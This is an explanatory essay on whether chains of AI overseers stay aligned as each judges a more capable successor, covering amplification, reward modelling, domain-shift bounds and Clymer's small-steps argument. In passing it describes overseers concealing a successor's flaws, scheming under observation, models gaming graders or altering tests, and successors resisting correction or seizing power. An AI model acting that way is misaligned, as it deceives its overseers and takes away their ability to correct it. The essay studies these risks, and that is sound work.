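# Can a chain of AI overseers stay aligned when each one works beyond what it was trained on?

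## How one AI system is meant to oversee the next

Iterative oversight is a family of proposals for aligning very capable AI systems one after another. An AI system is aligned when it does what its developers and users intend. Under these proposals, people align the first system themselves. That system helps them train and check a somewhat more capable successor, which then helps with the next one. The sequence is meant to reach systems whose work no person could check unaided. An overseer is any person or AI system that judges, scores or monitors another system's work, for training or for safety.

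### Why people need help

Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Our approach to alignment research*, an earlier OpenAI plan, calls this dependence a fundamental limitation of the method. People would struggle to find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and a model trained on their ratings might learn to tell them what they want to hear.

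*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human raters could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Waiting for results is a poor substitute for judging the work directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that one could judge an AI's economic policy by several years of growth figures, but feedback that slow is very hard to learn from.

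The hope that one AI system can oversee the next rests on the idea that judging work is often easier than doing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state this assumption explicitly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and draw an analogy to computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. They also note exceptions, such as a bare yes-or-no answer, which is about as hard to judge as to produce unless it comes with an explanation.

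AI assistance can make the judging easier still. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe a legal contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can read those lines and quickly judge whether the flaw is real. Shah and colleagues expect oversight to get harder as the capability gap between overseer and system widens. The reason for building a chain of overseers is that each system then has to oversee only a successor slightly more capable than itself.

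### The chain as an induction

The plan has the shape of a proof by induction, the method by which mathematicians establish a statement for every whole number. Number the systems 1, 2, 3 and so on. The argument then needs two premises:

- **Base case:** system 1 is aligned.
- **Inductive step:** for every *k*, if system *k* is aligned, then the process in which system *k* helps to train and check system *k*+1 produces an aligned system *k*+1.

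If both hold, every system in the chain is aligned, however long the chain. Leike and colleagues make this comparison themselves and say the argument works if one can bound how errors accumulate. They leave open whether small mistakes by one system lead to larger mistakes in the next. Unlike the inductive step in mathematics, which a mathematician proves once for all numbers, the step here is a claim about what a training process will do, and it has to come true again at every link.

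People have to handle the base case alone, because they don't yet have a trusted AI to help them. How hard it is depends on how capable the first system must be. Joshua Clymer, a researcher at Redwood Research, is optimistic in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that the first system doesn't need to be much smarter than people, or do much more work than people can evaluate.

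For the inductive step to work, an "aligned" overseer must do more than behave well on its own tasks. It must also be able to tell good work from bad in what its successor produces, and report honestly what it finds. Burns and colleagues define honesty as reporting what one believes to be true, so an honest overseer could still approve a flawed successor because it missed the flaw. An overseer could also see the flaw and choose not to report it. Shah and colleagues warn that AI monitors may do this with another system's bad actions if they are themselves misaligned.

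The plan uses "misalignment" only for cases where a system knowingly goes against its developer's intent. It excludes honest mistakes on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should catch most of them. This division is sensible for a single system but less so for a chain, where an overseer's honest mistake can become part of its successor's training.

### The main versions

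In **iterated amplification**, proposed by Paul Christiano, a person splits a question that is too hard to answer alone into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and combines the replies. The model then learns to predict the answers this team would give, which makes it a better assistant, so the next round starts with a stronger team. At each stage, the team is the overseer and the next version of the model is the successor. The process uses no outside measure of a good answer; the standard comes from how the person splits questions and combines the replies. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program standing in for the person. The model learned almost as fast as it did from correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas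 ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. They say these results don't show whether people can break up messy real-world tasks in the same way.

**Recursive reward modelling** keeps the human rater and adds AI helpers. A reward model learns from people's feedback to score another system's behaviour. In Leike and colleagues' scheme, the user trains the first agent, A₁, with a reward model and no AI help. Each agent Aₖ₋₁ then helps the user evaluate the next agent, Aₖ, by summarising material, supplying background or solving parts of the problem that the user has separated out. In their example, an agent writes a fantasy novel. The user cannot read every draft in full, so a helper summarises the plot, checks the grammar and tracks how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, but together they must cover everything that matters, because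 the new agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. As the chain grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and relies more on the helpers.

**Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size** doesn't use a human-led team. Burns and colleagues order models M₁ to Mₙ from smallest to largest, train M₂ on M₁'s answers, train M₃ on M₂'s answers, and so on. They tried this with models from the GPT-4 family and found that it helped on chess puzzles but little or not at all elsewhere. In amplification, the team is supposed to be better than the model that learns from it. Here each overseer is weaker than its student, so the method works only if the student learns what its overseer was meant to teach without copying the overseer's mistakes. Gordon Worley had already named the general idea in *Bootstrapped Alignment* (2021), a forum post that proposed using a "weakly"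 aligned AI, one not optimised hard enough to cause a catastrophe, to build an AI that is aligned by design. Worley's version has a single step, and Worley did not much like it, preferring to build an AI aligned by design from the start if anyone knew how.

**Handing alignment research to AI** goes furthest. In the other versions, people fix the procedure and AI systems supply judgments within it, but here the AI would also devise the procedure. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described OpenAI's plan to train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this plan. Clymer applies the idea to a chain of AI systems, in which automated researchers would begin by building a slightly more capable successor that people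 can still trust. He imagines the equivalent of 10,000 excellent researchers working at ten times human speed, though someone would still have to decide whether their research is sound.

### What developers say they will rely on

Google DeepMind has published the more detailed plan. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at human level, so their approach for sufficiently powerful systems "does not rely purely on human overseers" and uses AI to help oversee them. They call this amplified oversight. The goal is for a person's feedback on a single output to be as good as if that person understood all the system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited capacity to reflect.

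Most of the work Shah and colleagues plan on this concerns debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Debate alone is not a chain, since neither copy is more capable than the other. Two other parts of the plan are closer to one. Shah and colleagues consider using trusted language models alongside people to oversee superhuman AI, and they plan to have monitors that need little compute pass suspicious cases to more capable ones. People are to stay involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, though they may delegate some judgments as their trust in the AI grows. Shah and colleagues say that exactly how people will stay involved is an open question.

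Their plan also assumes that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps, so that developers can test their methods as they go. They are less enthusiastic than OpenAI about automated alignment research. They see it as a way to speed up the work rather than as the main goal, though they say the approach could be specialised for that purpose. They describe their discussion as closest to one published in 2023 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

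OpenAI's recent statements put more weight on automation. OpenAI wrote on its website in September 2026 that it could make its models better at mathematics research with extra focus, but does not prioritise this because it sees automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems) as urgent. One of the principles in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is to look for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. A chain of overseers would be such a method if it worked, but the principle does not by itself commit OpenAI to building one.

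### A running example, and the shifts in it

Clymer uses a short chain to show what each overseer would have to do. Developers begin with agents that carry out machine-learning research tasks that would take human experts about 12 months. He supposes that people can still reliably check whether these agents follow instructions. The developers then ask the 12-month agents to create a system that people can trust with harder, 24-month research tasks. Later they ask the 24-month agent to create a system that people can trust outside machine learning, on tasks that involve leadership and diplomacy.

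Clymer requires that building a trustworthy 24-month agent be a 12-month research task, and that building the leadership agent be a 24-month one. Otherwise, an agent would have to do something beyond what it has shown it can do.

He also suggests two ways a 12-month agent could judge work that it could not have produced. Many copies of it could together score a single 24-month agent. Or the 12-month agent could collect hard forecasting questions from historical data and withhold the answers. It could then mark forecasts it could not have made, because the correct answers come from the data rather than from its own judgment.

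Even in so short a chain, each overseer moves away from the conditions of its training in more than one way.

A **capability shift** occurs when an overseer judges work harder than anything it was trained or tested on. This happens when the 12-month agent evaluates the 24-month agent. The subject is still machine learning, but the projects are longer, and a flaw in one might become apparent only after more work than the overseer has ever followed through.

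A **domain shift** occurs when an overseer judges work that differs in subject or kind from what it was trained on, regardless of difficulty. The 24-month agent faces one when it has to decide whether its successor handles a negotiation well. It may also face a capability shift, but this is hard to establish because there is no obvious scale for comparing the difficulty of two years of machine-learning research with that of a peace settlement.

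A **role shift** occurs when people take a system trained to do tasks and put it in charge of judging or building other systems. This first happens at the first handover, when the 12-month agent stops doing research for its own sake and starts shaping another agent, and happens again when the 24-month agent builds the leadership agent. Leike and colleagues noted the same feature in recursive reward modelling, where helping to evaluate an agent is a different task from the one that agent is learning.

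| Overseer | What it judges | Shifts that enter |
|---|---|---|
| People | The 12-month research agent | None, if people can still check its work |
| 12-month research agent | The 24-month research agent | Capability, role |
| 24-month research agent | The leadership and diplomacy agent | Domain, role, possibly capability |

The size of the role shift depends on how one describes the job. Clymer treats building a successor as one more machine-learning research task, similar to those people already trust the agent to do, and he argues more generally that with steps this small, no overseer ever has to align a system vastly smarter than itself. But the new role also changes the agent's affordances, the actions open to it. When an agent trains its successor, rather than writing up an experiment in a report that people can read, it helps determine what the successor will do, including how the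 successor will judge the system after that.

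## The argument that an overseer's record does not carry over

Each of these shifts takes an overseer away from the work on which people checked it. The central argument against iterative oversight is that people then lose their grounds for trusting its judgments. The argument has four premises:

1. People trust an overseer because it did well on tests whose correct answers they knew.
2. Those tests cover certain kinds of task, up to a certain level of difficulty.
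3. Overseeing a successor lies outside that range.
4. Good results inside the range do not, without some further reason, show that results outside it will be good.

If all four hold, and nobody can supply the further reason, the tests do not support trusting the overseer with a successor.

Defenders of the chain mostly deny premise 3. They argue that if each step is small, the new job stays close to work the overseer has already done well. But the argument also depends heavily on premise 4, because people often extrapolate from limited tests. An examiner may watch a learner drive around town for half an hour and then issue a licence that also covers motorways at night. This is reasonable because millions of earlier drivers passed similar tests, and we know roughly how well they drove afterwards. Nobody has a comparable history of AI systems overseeing more capable ones, so the further reason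 has to come from elsewhere.

In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Clymer cites research in which models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed programming instructions and instructions in other languages. He thinks this happens because a model already has the concept of following instructions from its earlier training on text, so a little more data is enough to bring out the behaviour. This is one reason to expect some of an overseer's good conduct to carry over, but it is stronger evidence that the overseer would be willing to reject an unsafe successor than that it would be able to recognise one.

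### How much the argument can establish

At a minimum, the argument undermines people's confidence in an overseer's judgment. If the 12-month agent approves the 24-month agent, it may well be right, but people can't tell this from its past results.

A gap in the evidence does not show that the chain will fail. That conclusion requires evidence that the overseer's judgment gets worse outside the tested range, that every other check misses its mistakes, and that those mistakes leave the successor with aims that people would reject.

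Clymer's essay summarises how Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the strong conclusion. Developers train AI on tasks that are easy to grade, in settings where it cannot cause a disaster. Later the AI becomes far more capable and gains new options. For example, it might be able to replace people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. Training never rewarded or punished that choice, because the AI did not have it then. So far this is the modest argument, applied to an AI's goals instead of its judgment. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the strong conclusion by also claiming that the vast majority of the ends such an AI might pursue are incompatible with human survival.

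Clymer doesn't think the argument is completely false, but he thinks it is compatible with any probability of AI takeover between 10% and 90%. He takes Yudkowsky to put the figure above 98%. A commenter on the essay replied that being unsure of an answer is no reason to treat every answer as equally likely. For example, someone asked for the last digit of 139! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 139) might think it could be anything, but it has to be 0 because one of the numbers being multiplied is 10. The commenter is right that a good argument could show that failure is nearly certain even if most people hadn't noticed the argument, but someone still has to produce it.

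*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* tries to make this argument for AI that can carry out scientific projects as large as the Manhattan Project. Such projects keep running into obstacles that nobody foresaw, so an AI that can finish one must be able to work out new strategies as it goes, and it will act much like something that pursues outcomes. Training that scores only outward behaviour cannot determine which outcomes those are, because many different goals would have produced the same behaviour.

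The report adds that an AI doing research learns new facts and skills, so its capabilities change while it works. This extends premise 3, since an overseer could drift away from the system that people tested even if nobody gave it a new job. The report argues throughout that current methods will probably produce misaligned AI, not that alignment is impossible. It expresses fair confidence in most of its individual claims, but also says that some sections likely contain mistakes, which could plausibly change its conclusions dramatically.

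### A bound on error in a new domain

Learning theory offers a more exact way to state premise 4. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied what happens when someone trains a classifier on one kind of data and uses it on another. Their example is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then adapted for a new user. The classifier gives one of two answers, which for an overseer might be "sound" and "flawed". Leaving out a term that allows for the limited size of samples, their result is:

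**error on new tasks ≤ error on old tasks + ½*d* + λ**

The *d* stands for the divergence between the two sets of tasks. Suppose the 12-month agent might have learned either of two rules for judging research. One is to reject a project if its code fails the tests, and the other is to reject it if its conclusions don't follow from its results. These rules might disagree about 10% of short projects but 30% of long ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. The divergence is twice the largest such gap between any two rules the overseer could have learned. When it is large, a good record on the old tasks may not show which rule the overseer is using.

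λ (lambda) measures whether any one rule can do both the old and new tasks well. It is the lowest sum of error rates on the two tasks that any single rule can achieve.

The proof has three steps. On the new tasks, the overseer can be wrong only where it disagrees with this best rule or where the best rule is wrong. The overseer disagrees with the best rule at most ½*d* more often on the new tasks than on the old ones. On the old tasks, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½*d* gives the bound.

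Now suppose that the 12-month agent gives the wrong verdict on 3% of the projects on which people tested it. Suppose also that half the divergence between those projects and 24-month ones is 0.20, and that the best single rule is wrong about 1% of each, so that λ is 0.02. Then the bound is:

0.03 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.25

The old record, taken with these figures, no longer rules out an error rate as high as 25% on the longer projects. The agent's actual rate could still be 3% or lower, but a developer who wanted to promise a rate below 25% would need other evidence.

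Divergence is easier to estimate than λ. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate divergence without correct answers on the new tasks, by training a classifier to tell old examples from new ones. The harder they are to tell apart, the smaller the divergence. Estimating λ, however, requires correct answers on the new tasks, and people need an AI overseer because they can't easily produce those answers themselves.

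A small divergence does not by itself ensure that an overseer's record carries over. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a simple example. In it, 2,000 tasks are spaced evenly along a line, alternating between new and old. The right verdict is "sound" for every new task and "flawed" for every old one. The overseer can learn only rules with a single cut-off, which call everything below some point sound and everything above it flawed. An overseer that calls everything flawed has a perfect record on the old tasks but is wrong about every new one.

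Yet the divergence between the two sets of tasks is small, because any stretch of the line contains nearly equal numbers of each. With a thousand tasks of each kind, half the divergence is only 0.001. But λ is 0.999, because no cut-off works for both sets. The bound is therefore 1, which is also the overseer's actual error in this case.

Ben-David, Luu and their co-authors also prove that no learning method can overcome this problem without correct answers from the new domain or some further assumption. They say that people, animals and machines clearly do adapt to new domains in practice, so their theorem limits what anyone can guarantee and does not show that adaptation usually fails. In a chain of overseers, a small step is therefore reassuring only if the overseer could learn a single way of judging that works both before and after it.

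The bound assumes that new tasks come from a fixed source that does not depend on the overseer's weaknesses. In a real chain, training pushes the successor towards whatever the overseer approves, including flawed work that the overseer fails to catch. An overseer that is wrong about 3% of ordinary projects could therefore be wrong far more often about projects from a successor trained this way.

### Judges who reward the wrong answers

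Critics of handing alignment research to AI also question whether the overseer's original record was sound, which has been assumed so far. They ask how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones.

Suppose a research foundation believes, for poor reasons, that a dangerous technology is decades away. It holds an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong, but its judges always give the prize to someone who says the danger is even smaller than the foundation thinks. If the foundation trains an AI on its judges' verdicts, it should expect the AI to write essays those judges would reward. It has no obvious way to get an AI that tells it the judges are mistaken.

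A commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* recalls an early experiment that used human feedback to train a simulated hand to hold a ball. The hand learned to look as if it were holding the ball, because that was easier and the graders couldn't see the difference. The commenter asks readers to imagine the same thing happening with arguments about whether an alignment plan will work.

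This challenge applies even when the tasks don't change. The AI can do exactly what its training rewarded, on the kind of task it was trained on, and still be useless as an adviser. The problem would be less serious if the judges' mistakes were random, because a model trained on enough verdicts might still learn the correct pattern. But the foundation's judges all share the same bias, so the model learns it too.

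One possible solution is to reward good methods and pay less attention to conclusions. The foundation could train its AI to change its mind in response to evidence as the most reasonable people do, and then let it think for much longer than any person could. Judges who are wrong about a subject can often recognise a careless experiment or a sensible response to new data. If the foundation's judges can do this, the AI could eventually come to understand the subject better than they do. But the foundation would still have to trust its judges to recognise reasonable thinking, and judges who like reassurance may well find reassuring arguments more reasonable.

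### Easy checks and hard ones

Developers can rely less on human opinion when they can check the answer to a task automatically. For example, they can run a program's tests or compare a forecast about a past event with what happened. They could train an AI mostly on tasks like these until it was a better researcher than they are, and then ask it whether its successor is safe.

But an AI could become excellent at problems with checkable answers without learning to judge whether a successor is safe. People would have trouble noticing, because that judgment is hard to check. A commenter on Clymer's essay gives the example of Claude, which in 2025 still cheated on some programming tasks that would take a person an hour. Developers can automatically check whether Claude has altered the tests for those tasks, or perhaps ask a second copy of Claude to review its work. Alignment research is much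 harder to check. If Claude proposes a change that is supposed to make another AI follow instructions more reliably, someone has to work out whether the change does that or instead helps the AI evade further oversight.

Developers could finish training an AI on tasks that are hard to check, much as they now finish training chatbots with human feedback. But someone would have to score the AI's answers, which brings back the problem of unreliable judges. Clymer's idea of withholding the answers to historical forecasting questions doesn't help much either, because there is no record of which highly capable successors turned out to be safe.

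Still, the two kinds of work have much in common. Spotting a hidden assumption or designing a fair experiment is useful in both, and an AI that finds subtle bugs in software would probably find some of the flaws in a successor. The objection is that people can't tell from its record on software whether it would miss the flaws that matter most. This objection therefore also supports the modest conclusion.

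### Whether "aligned" means the same thing at every level

The inductive argument for the chain assumes that alignment is a single property that each system passes on to the next as capability grows. An objection to ALBA, one of Christiano's early proposals for building a series of aligned agents, is that alignment may not exist as a property separate from capability.

Suppose a person gives the first agent a measure of human happiness to maximise. The measure works well in ordinary circumstances and in the few strange ones that people thought to consider. Each agent passes it on unchanged to a more capable agent, until one is powerful enough to change the world in ways nobody considered, and maximising the measure there has disastrous results. No agent betrayed the one before it. The last agent is plainly misaligned, but in a sense the first was too, and lacked the power to do any harm.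 "Aligned" would then always mean "aligned at this level of capability", and one agent's alignment at its own level would not show that the next is aligned at a higher one.

A defender can answer by defining an aligned agent as one that does its best to do what people want. If it hands its successor a measure that would clearly lead to disaster, it has failed to do what people want, even if it copied the measure perfectly. This definition makes sense at every level of capability, so the induction is at least coherent.

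People can infer an agent's aims only from the situations in which they have watched it, and a trained system may behave quite differently in others. Good intentions are also not enough for a job that takes skill. A kind and conscientious musician suddenly put in charge of a country's economy might do great damage, even though the kindness was real. Similarly, an overseer that has to decide whether a successor's answer to an unfamiliar moral question is acceptable needs a kind of judgment that its earlier good behaviour may never have required.

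### Too dangerous to trust

Yudkowsky and Soares think the chain cannot start safely, because any AI that people could safely use would be too weak to help solve the alignment problem. In a passage that *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes from their book, they say that a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem and, if it were honest, would tell its developers so. An AI that could solve it would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and nobody should build or trust an AI like that before solving it.

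Clymer replies that the work doesn't require a genius, only 12-month agents that people can trust. Thousands of these agents working together might achieve more than the smartest person, but he doubts that a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over.

Clymer accepts that agents near the start of the chain might be capable of seizing power, but to do so they would have to break their instructions on a research task similar to the ones they were trained on. He contrasts this with putting an AI in charge of an autonomous military and telling it to do what it thinks best, a situation unlike anything in its training. The agents might still be scheming, which means behaving well under observation to pursue other goals later. Clymer thinks they may or may not do this, and sees no reason to be confident that they will.

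His reply works if alignment research consists largely of year-long tasks that resemble one another. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* gives a reason to doubt this. Its writers expect useful alignment research to involve new mathematics in which each result builds on the last, experiments to test the theory, and software engineering on the scale of today's largest AI models. Two such projects could each take a year and have little else in common. But the writers state this expectation mainly as their own belief and say they will not argue for it further.

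Running thousands of agents at once may also help less than it sounds if each discovery depends on the one before. Clymer concedes that this could be a serious limit. He suggests that AI systems short of time could arrange a national or international pause, since even one year of automated research might be worth more than ten years of human work. His answer depends on alignment research being easy enough for an AI that people could trust. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim depends on the opposite, and neither side has settled how hard the research is.

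### Relying on an untried method

Some critics reject the plan on more general grounds. They argue that a developer that plans to have AI solve alignment is admitting it doesn't know how to do so itself, and is betting on an untried method for a problem of unknown difficulty, when failure could kill everyone. One comparison is with a space agency that plans to reach the Moon before anyone has invented metalworking, and that counts switching its wooden rockets from maple to oak as good progress.

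This criticism rests only on the modest conclusion and the view that people who take a risk this large should first show that it is acceptable. Whether it counts against the chain depends on the alternatives. Every method of aligning AI much smarter than people is untried, including leaving the work to human researchers, so novelty is a reason not to build such AI yet but is not by itself a reason to prefer one method to another.

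A developer might answer that if it holds back, a competitor will build the same thing less carefully, so a risky chain is the least bad option. The critics take this argument seriously but don't accept it. They reply that a developer who believes it should say publicly that its plan has an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, and should support a global halt until someone can show that such systems are safe.

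## The reply that small steps keep tasks familiar

Clymer rejects the third premise of the central argument, that overseeing a successor falls outside the range of tasks on which people tested the overseer. If each successor is only slightly more capable than its overseer, the overseer's new task differs only slightly from tasks it has already done well. If this claim (here called the continuity of tasks) is true, a developer who has seen good behaviour persist through many small changes has some reason to expect it to persist through one more.

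### From three months of work to 64 years

Clymer's simplest version of the chain uses simulated people. Developers train an AI to do what an excellent alignment researcher would do in three months. Once they trust this simulation, they have it build another that does what the same researcher would do in six months. The six-month simulation builds a twelve-month one, and so on. Eight doublings take the chain from three months to 64 years.

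If the three-month simulation had to judge 64 years of work directly, the project would be 256 times as long as any it had done. In the chain, each overseer judges work at most twice as long as its own.

Each simulation has to build a successor that is as good as the real researcher would be, and make sure that the successor isn't scheming. Clymer thinks scheming is the main worry. Suppose an AI behaved safely in tests, its next task closely resembles those tests, and developers have found that safe behaviour usually carries over between similar tasks. A sudden, dangerous failure would then be strange unless something intelligent caused it. An outsider might have tricked the AI with a carefully written input, or someone might have tampered with its training data. If developers can rule out both, the remaining explanation is that the AI changed its behaviour on purpose, perhaps because it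 noticed that the test was over.

This reasoning depends on how similar the new task is to the old one. The musician who damaged a country's economy lacked a skill that the old job had never required, and wasn't scheming. Clymer replies to such examples that developers will train these systems to follow instructions, so the systems won't need to settle new moral questions when the stakes are high. People can forbid outcomes they would obviously dislike and put off decisions they are unsure about. That lowers the skill required, but a system that builds its own successor will still make many choices that nobody has given it instructions about.

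The steps are also small only in relative terms. Going from 32 years of work to 64 is a doubling, just like going from three months to six, but it adds 32 years in which a project can go wrong in ways no shorter project has.

### Whether many short efforts add up to a long one

A simulation that is good for three months of work has to judge six months of work. Clymer suggests running many copies of it. He would bet that ten copies, each working for three months, could tell whether another simulation was as competent as the researcher would be after six months. Together, the copies might even produce the work expected of the six-month simulation, which developers could then use to train it.

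Critics reply that some work can't be divided like this. A mathematician may need a definition in the fifth month that nobody could have written before seeing a proof fail in the fourth. Computer scientists know of many calculations that extra processors do little to speed up unless the number of processors grows exponentially. The copies could instead work one after another, but then each would have to leave notes on what it had learned. After five months on a problem, a researcher has a sense of which approaches are hopeless, and much of it never gets written down.

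One could avoid this by dividing the work more finely, until each copy performs a single logical operation in an enormous computation. The copies could then compute almost anything, but people could no longer conclude that the whole was safe because each copy was, just as nobody can tell what a program does by checking that every transistor works.

Ought, a research non-profit, tested this kind of division with human participants. In one experiment, programmers took short turns at a hard problem, each relying on notes left by the people before. Critics of the small-steps argument regard these experiments as a plain failure. The experiments are weaker evidence about Clymer's chain than about very fine divisions of labour, because someone with three months, unlike someone with a few minutes, can spend the first week reading notes. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a good split exists.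 In Christiano and colleagues' successful tests on toy problems, the researchers supplied a program already able to split each question.

Clymer concedes that teams of copies are probably a very inefficient way to build a successor, and says he uses them because they are easy to describe. He expects early AI researchers to train their successors roughly the way people trained them, and perhaps to discover better methods later. In that case the copies would only have to judge the successor's work, which is easier to divide than doing it. Ten reviewers can each take a different part of a two-year project and rerun its experiments. But they could miss a flaw in how the parts fit together, because someone has to keep the whole project in mind to see it.

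### Oversight that grows with capability

In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Clymer considers the objection that the chain only hides an extreme shift by cutting it into pieces. He replies that no overseer ever faces the extreme shift, because the labour available for oversight grows along with capability. As AI systems do more work, they become harder for people to evaluate, but they also put more work into evaluating one another.

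To illustrate this, he imagines superintelligent systems in 2035 building Dyson spheres, vast structures for collecting a star's energy. People could not check such a project, but he thinks they wouldn't need to, because a slightly weaker superintelligence would check it for them. Whether people could trust that one would depend on the system that trained it, and so on back to a system not much smarter than people, whose work they could still evaluate. A commenter pointed out that this argument probably loses something at every link, and the losses could add up over a long chain.

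Clymer refers readers to Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) for a more detailed account of how oversight keeps pace. Carlsmith credits much of the essay's framework to Clymer and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher at Redwood Research. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if the three had reached the view independently.

More labour helps only if the overseers have some chance of noticing what is wrong. Suppose each copy of an overseer has a 10% chance of spotting a certain flaw, independently of the others. At least one of twenty copies would then find it about 88% of the time. But if recognising the flaw takes a concept that none of them has, even twenty thousand copies will miss it. Copies of one model are also unlikely to be independent, because they learned from the same data.

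It therefore matters what a small increase in capability consists of. If a 24-month project is mostly two 12-month projects placed end to end, an overseer needs extra labour. But if the longer project depends on ideas that never come up in shorter ones, extra labour is a poor substitute for understanding.

### Trust without control

Researchers say people control an AI when they have made sure it cannot do serious harm, whatever its aims. They have to trust it when it could do harm and they rely on it not to. Clymer calls an AI trustworthy if its behaviour in tests represents its behaviour in use in every respect that matters for safety.

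Each system in Clymer's chain can control its successor only briefly. The three-month simulation can control its six-month successor by giving it short tasks and checking the results, but it then has to trust the successor to build the twelve-month simulation. The people who started the chain could not restrain the systems at the end of it. Clymer accepts this but argues that people could still trust those last systems to do thousands of years' worth of useful work, even though they would be fully capable of doing something else.

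One critic compared the plan to having people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on, until those with an IQ of 60 are supposedly in charge of a government of people with an IQ of 140. Clymer accepted the comparison provided that "controlling" was replaced with "creating". The change matters because a creator can shape what its creation wants and doesn't have to keep outwitting it. But a creator has less chance to fix a mistake. An overseer that misjudges its successor's motives may still prevent harm while it controls the successor. Once it gives up control, the successor can build its own successor with the same bad motives, and both may resist correction.

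Clymer asks whether handing over to AI agents would be safer than keeping people in the role, and doesn't claim it would be safe in absolute terms. Human overseers can leak secrets, tamper with training data, collude with a misaligned AI or make mistakes. If AI agents were more trustworthy than these people and more capable at everything the job requires, replacing the people would reduce the risk.

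The remaining risk could be very large. Clymer acknowledges that safe behaviour might break down quickly whether or not people stay involved. He also assumes in his comparison that someone will keep building more capable systems, while critics of the plan would rather that work stopped.

### What Google DeepMind assumes about gradual progress

Google DeepMind's safety plan includes an assumption that looks much like Clymer's. Under this assumption, which Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, general AI capabilities will not make large, discontinuous jumps when the inputs to AI development, such as computing power and research effort, increase gradually.

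The assumption limits how much capability can change for a given change in inputs, but not how fast capability can grow in calendar time. Suppose each doubling of inputs makes AI systems modestly more capable. If inputs double every year, developers have a year to test each new level of capability. If AI systems take over AI research and inputs start to double every week, developers have only a week, even though progress is as continuous as before. The assumption also doesn't cover a developer that multiplies its inputs a hundredfold in a single training run.

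Even if there is plenty of time, approximate continuity does not guarantee that tasks stay familiar, because it concerns only how capable the systems are. Whether an overseer's next job resembles its last one also depends on what people ask it to judge, what powers they give it and its successor, and whether anyone can find out if its judgments were right.

### Four kinds of continuity

It helps to separate four things that might change gradually from one link of the chain to the next.

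| Kind of continuity | What stays nearly the same for the overseer | A case where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How skilled the successor is at familiar work | A new training method produces a far stronger player of the same game |
| Task content | The subject and kind of work it judges | An overseer of research projects starts to judge peace negotiations |
| Affordances | The actions open to it and to its successor | A developer gives an unchanged model access to money or a computing cluster |
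| Checkability | How well anyone can find out whether its verdict was right | Forecasts of past events give way to forecasts of the next fifty years |

A system's capability can grow gradually while the range of work it can take on changes abruptly. If a project has 100 steps and fails when any one of them goes wrong, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish fewer than 1% of such projects, assuming its mistakes are independent. At 99% per step, it will finish about 37%. Tests of single steps would therefore show only modest progress even as the system suddenly became useful for a new class of work.

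Task content can also change abruptly because people choose to change it, as when Clymer's developers move from machine learning to leadership and diplomacy. Clymer requires that building the leadership agent be a 24-month machine-learning task. Even if it is, the overseer must also judge whether the new agent negotiates well, and machine-learning research may not have taught it to do that, however much it has done.

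A defender can try to fill the gap with intermediate tasks. The agents might first bargain over computing time inside one company, then over contracts between companies, and only later over treaties. A commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* doubts that such a series can always be found, because they think different levels of capability bring different kinds of alignment problem, so a solution to one may be little help with the next. The commenter describes defenders as imagining that an aligned executive assistant can align a doctor, who can align a legislator, who can align the head of an enormous engineering project, and that they can insert another step whenever a leap looks too large.

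The same commenter asks how an AI that makes sure chatbots don't offend people could move smoothly to overseeing models that design drugs. In one plausible series of steps, the AI would check a chatbot's medical advice, then its summaries of drug trials, then predictions about which existing drugs are toxic, and finally predictions about new molecules. No step changes the subject matter very much, but the last one takes away the means of checking the answer. Doctors have recorded what existing drugs do to people, and nobody has such records for a molecule that a model has just invented.

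Affordances can change separately from both. A developer can give a model new permissions overnight without making it any more capable. A slightly more capable model can also gain affordances that nobody meant to give it, for example by finding a security flaw that its predecessor missed. Keeping affordances fixed does not prevent the other changes, since a system may learn to use the same tools far more skilfully.

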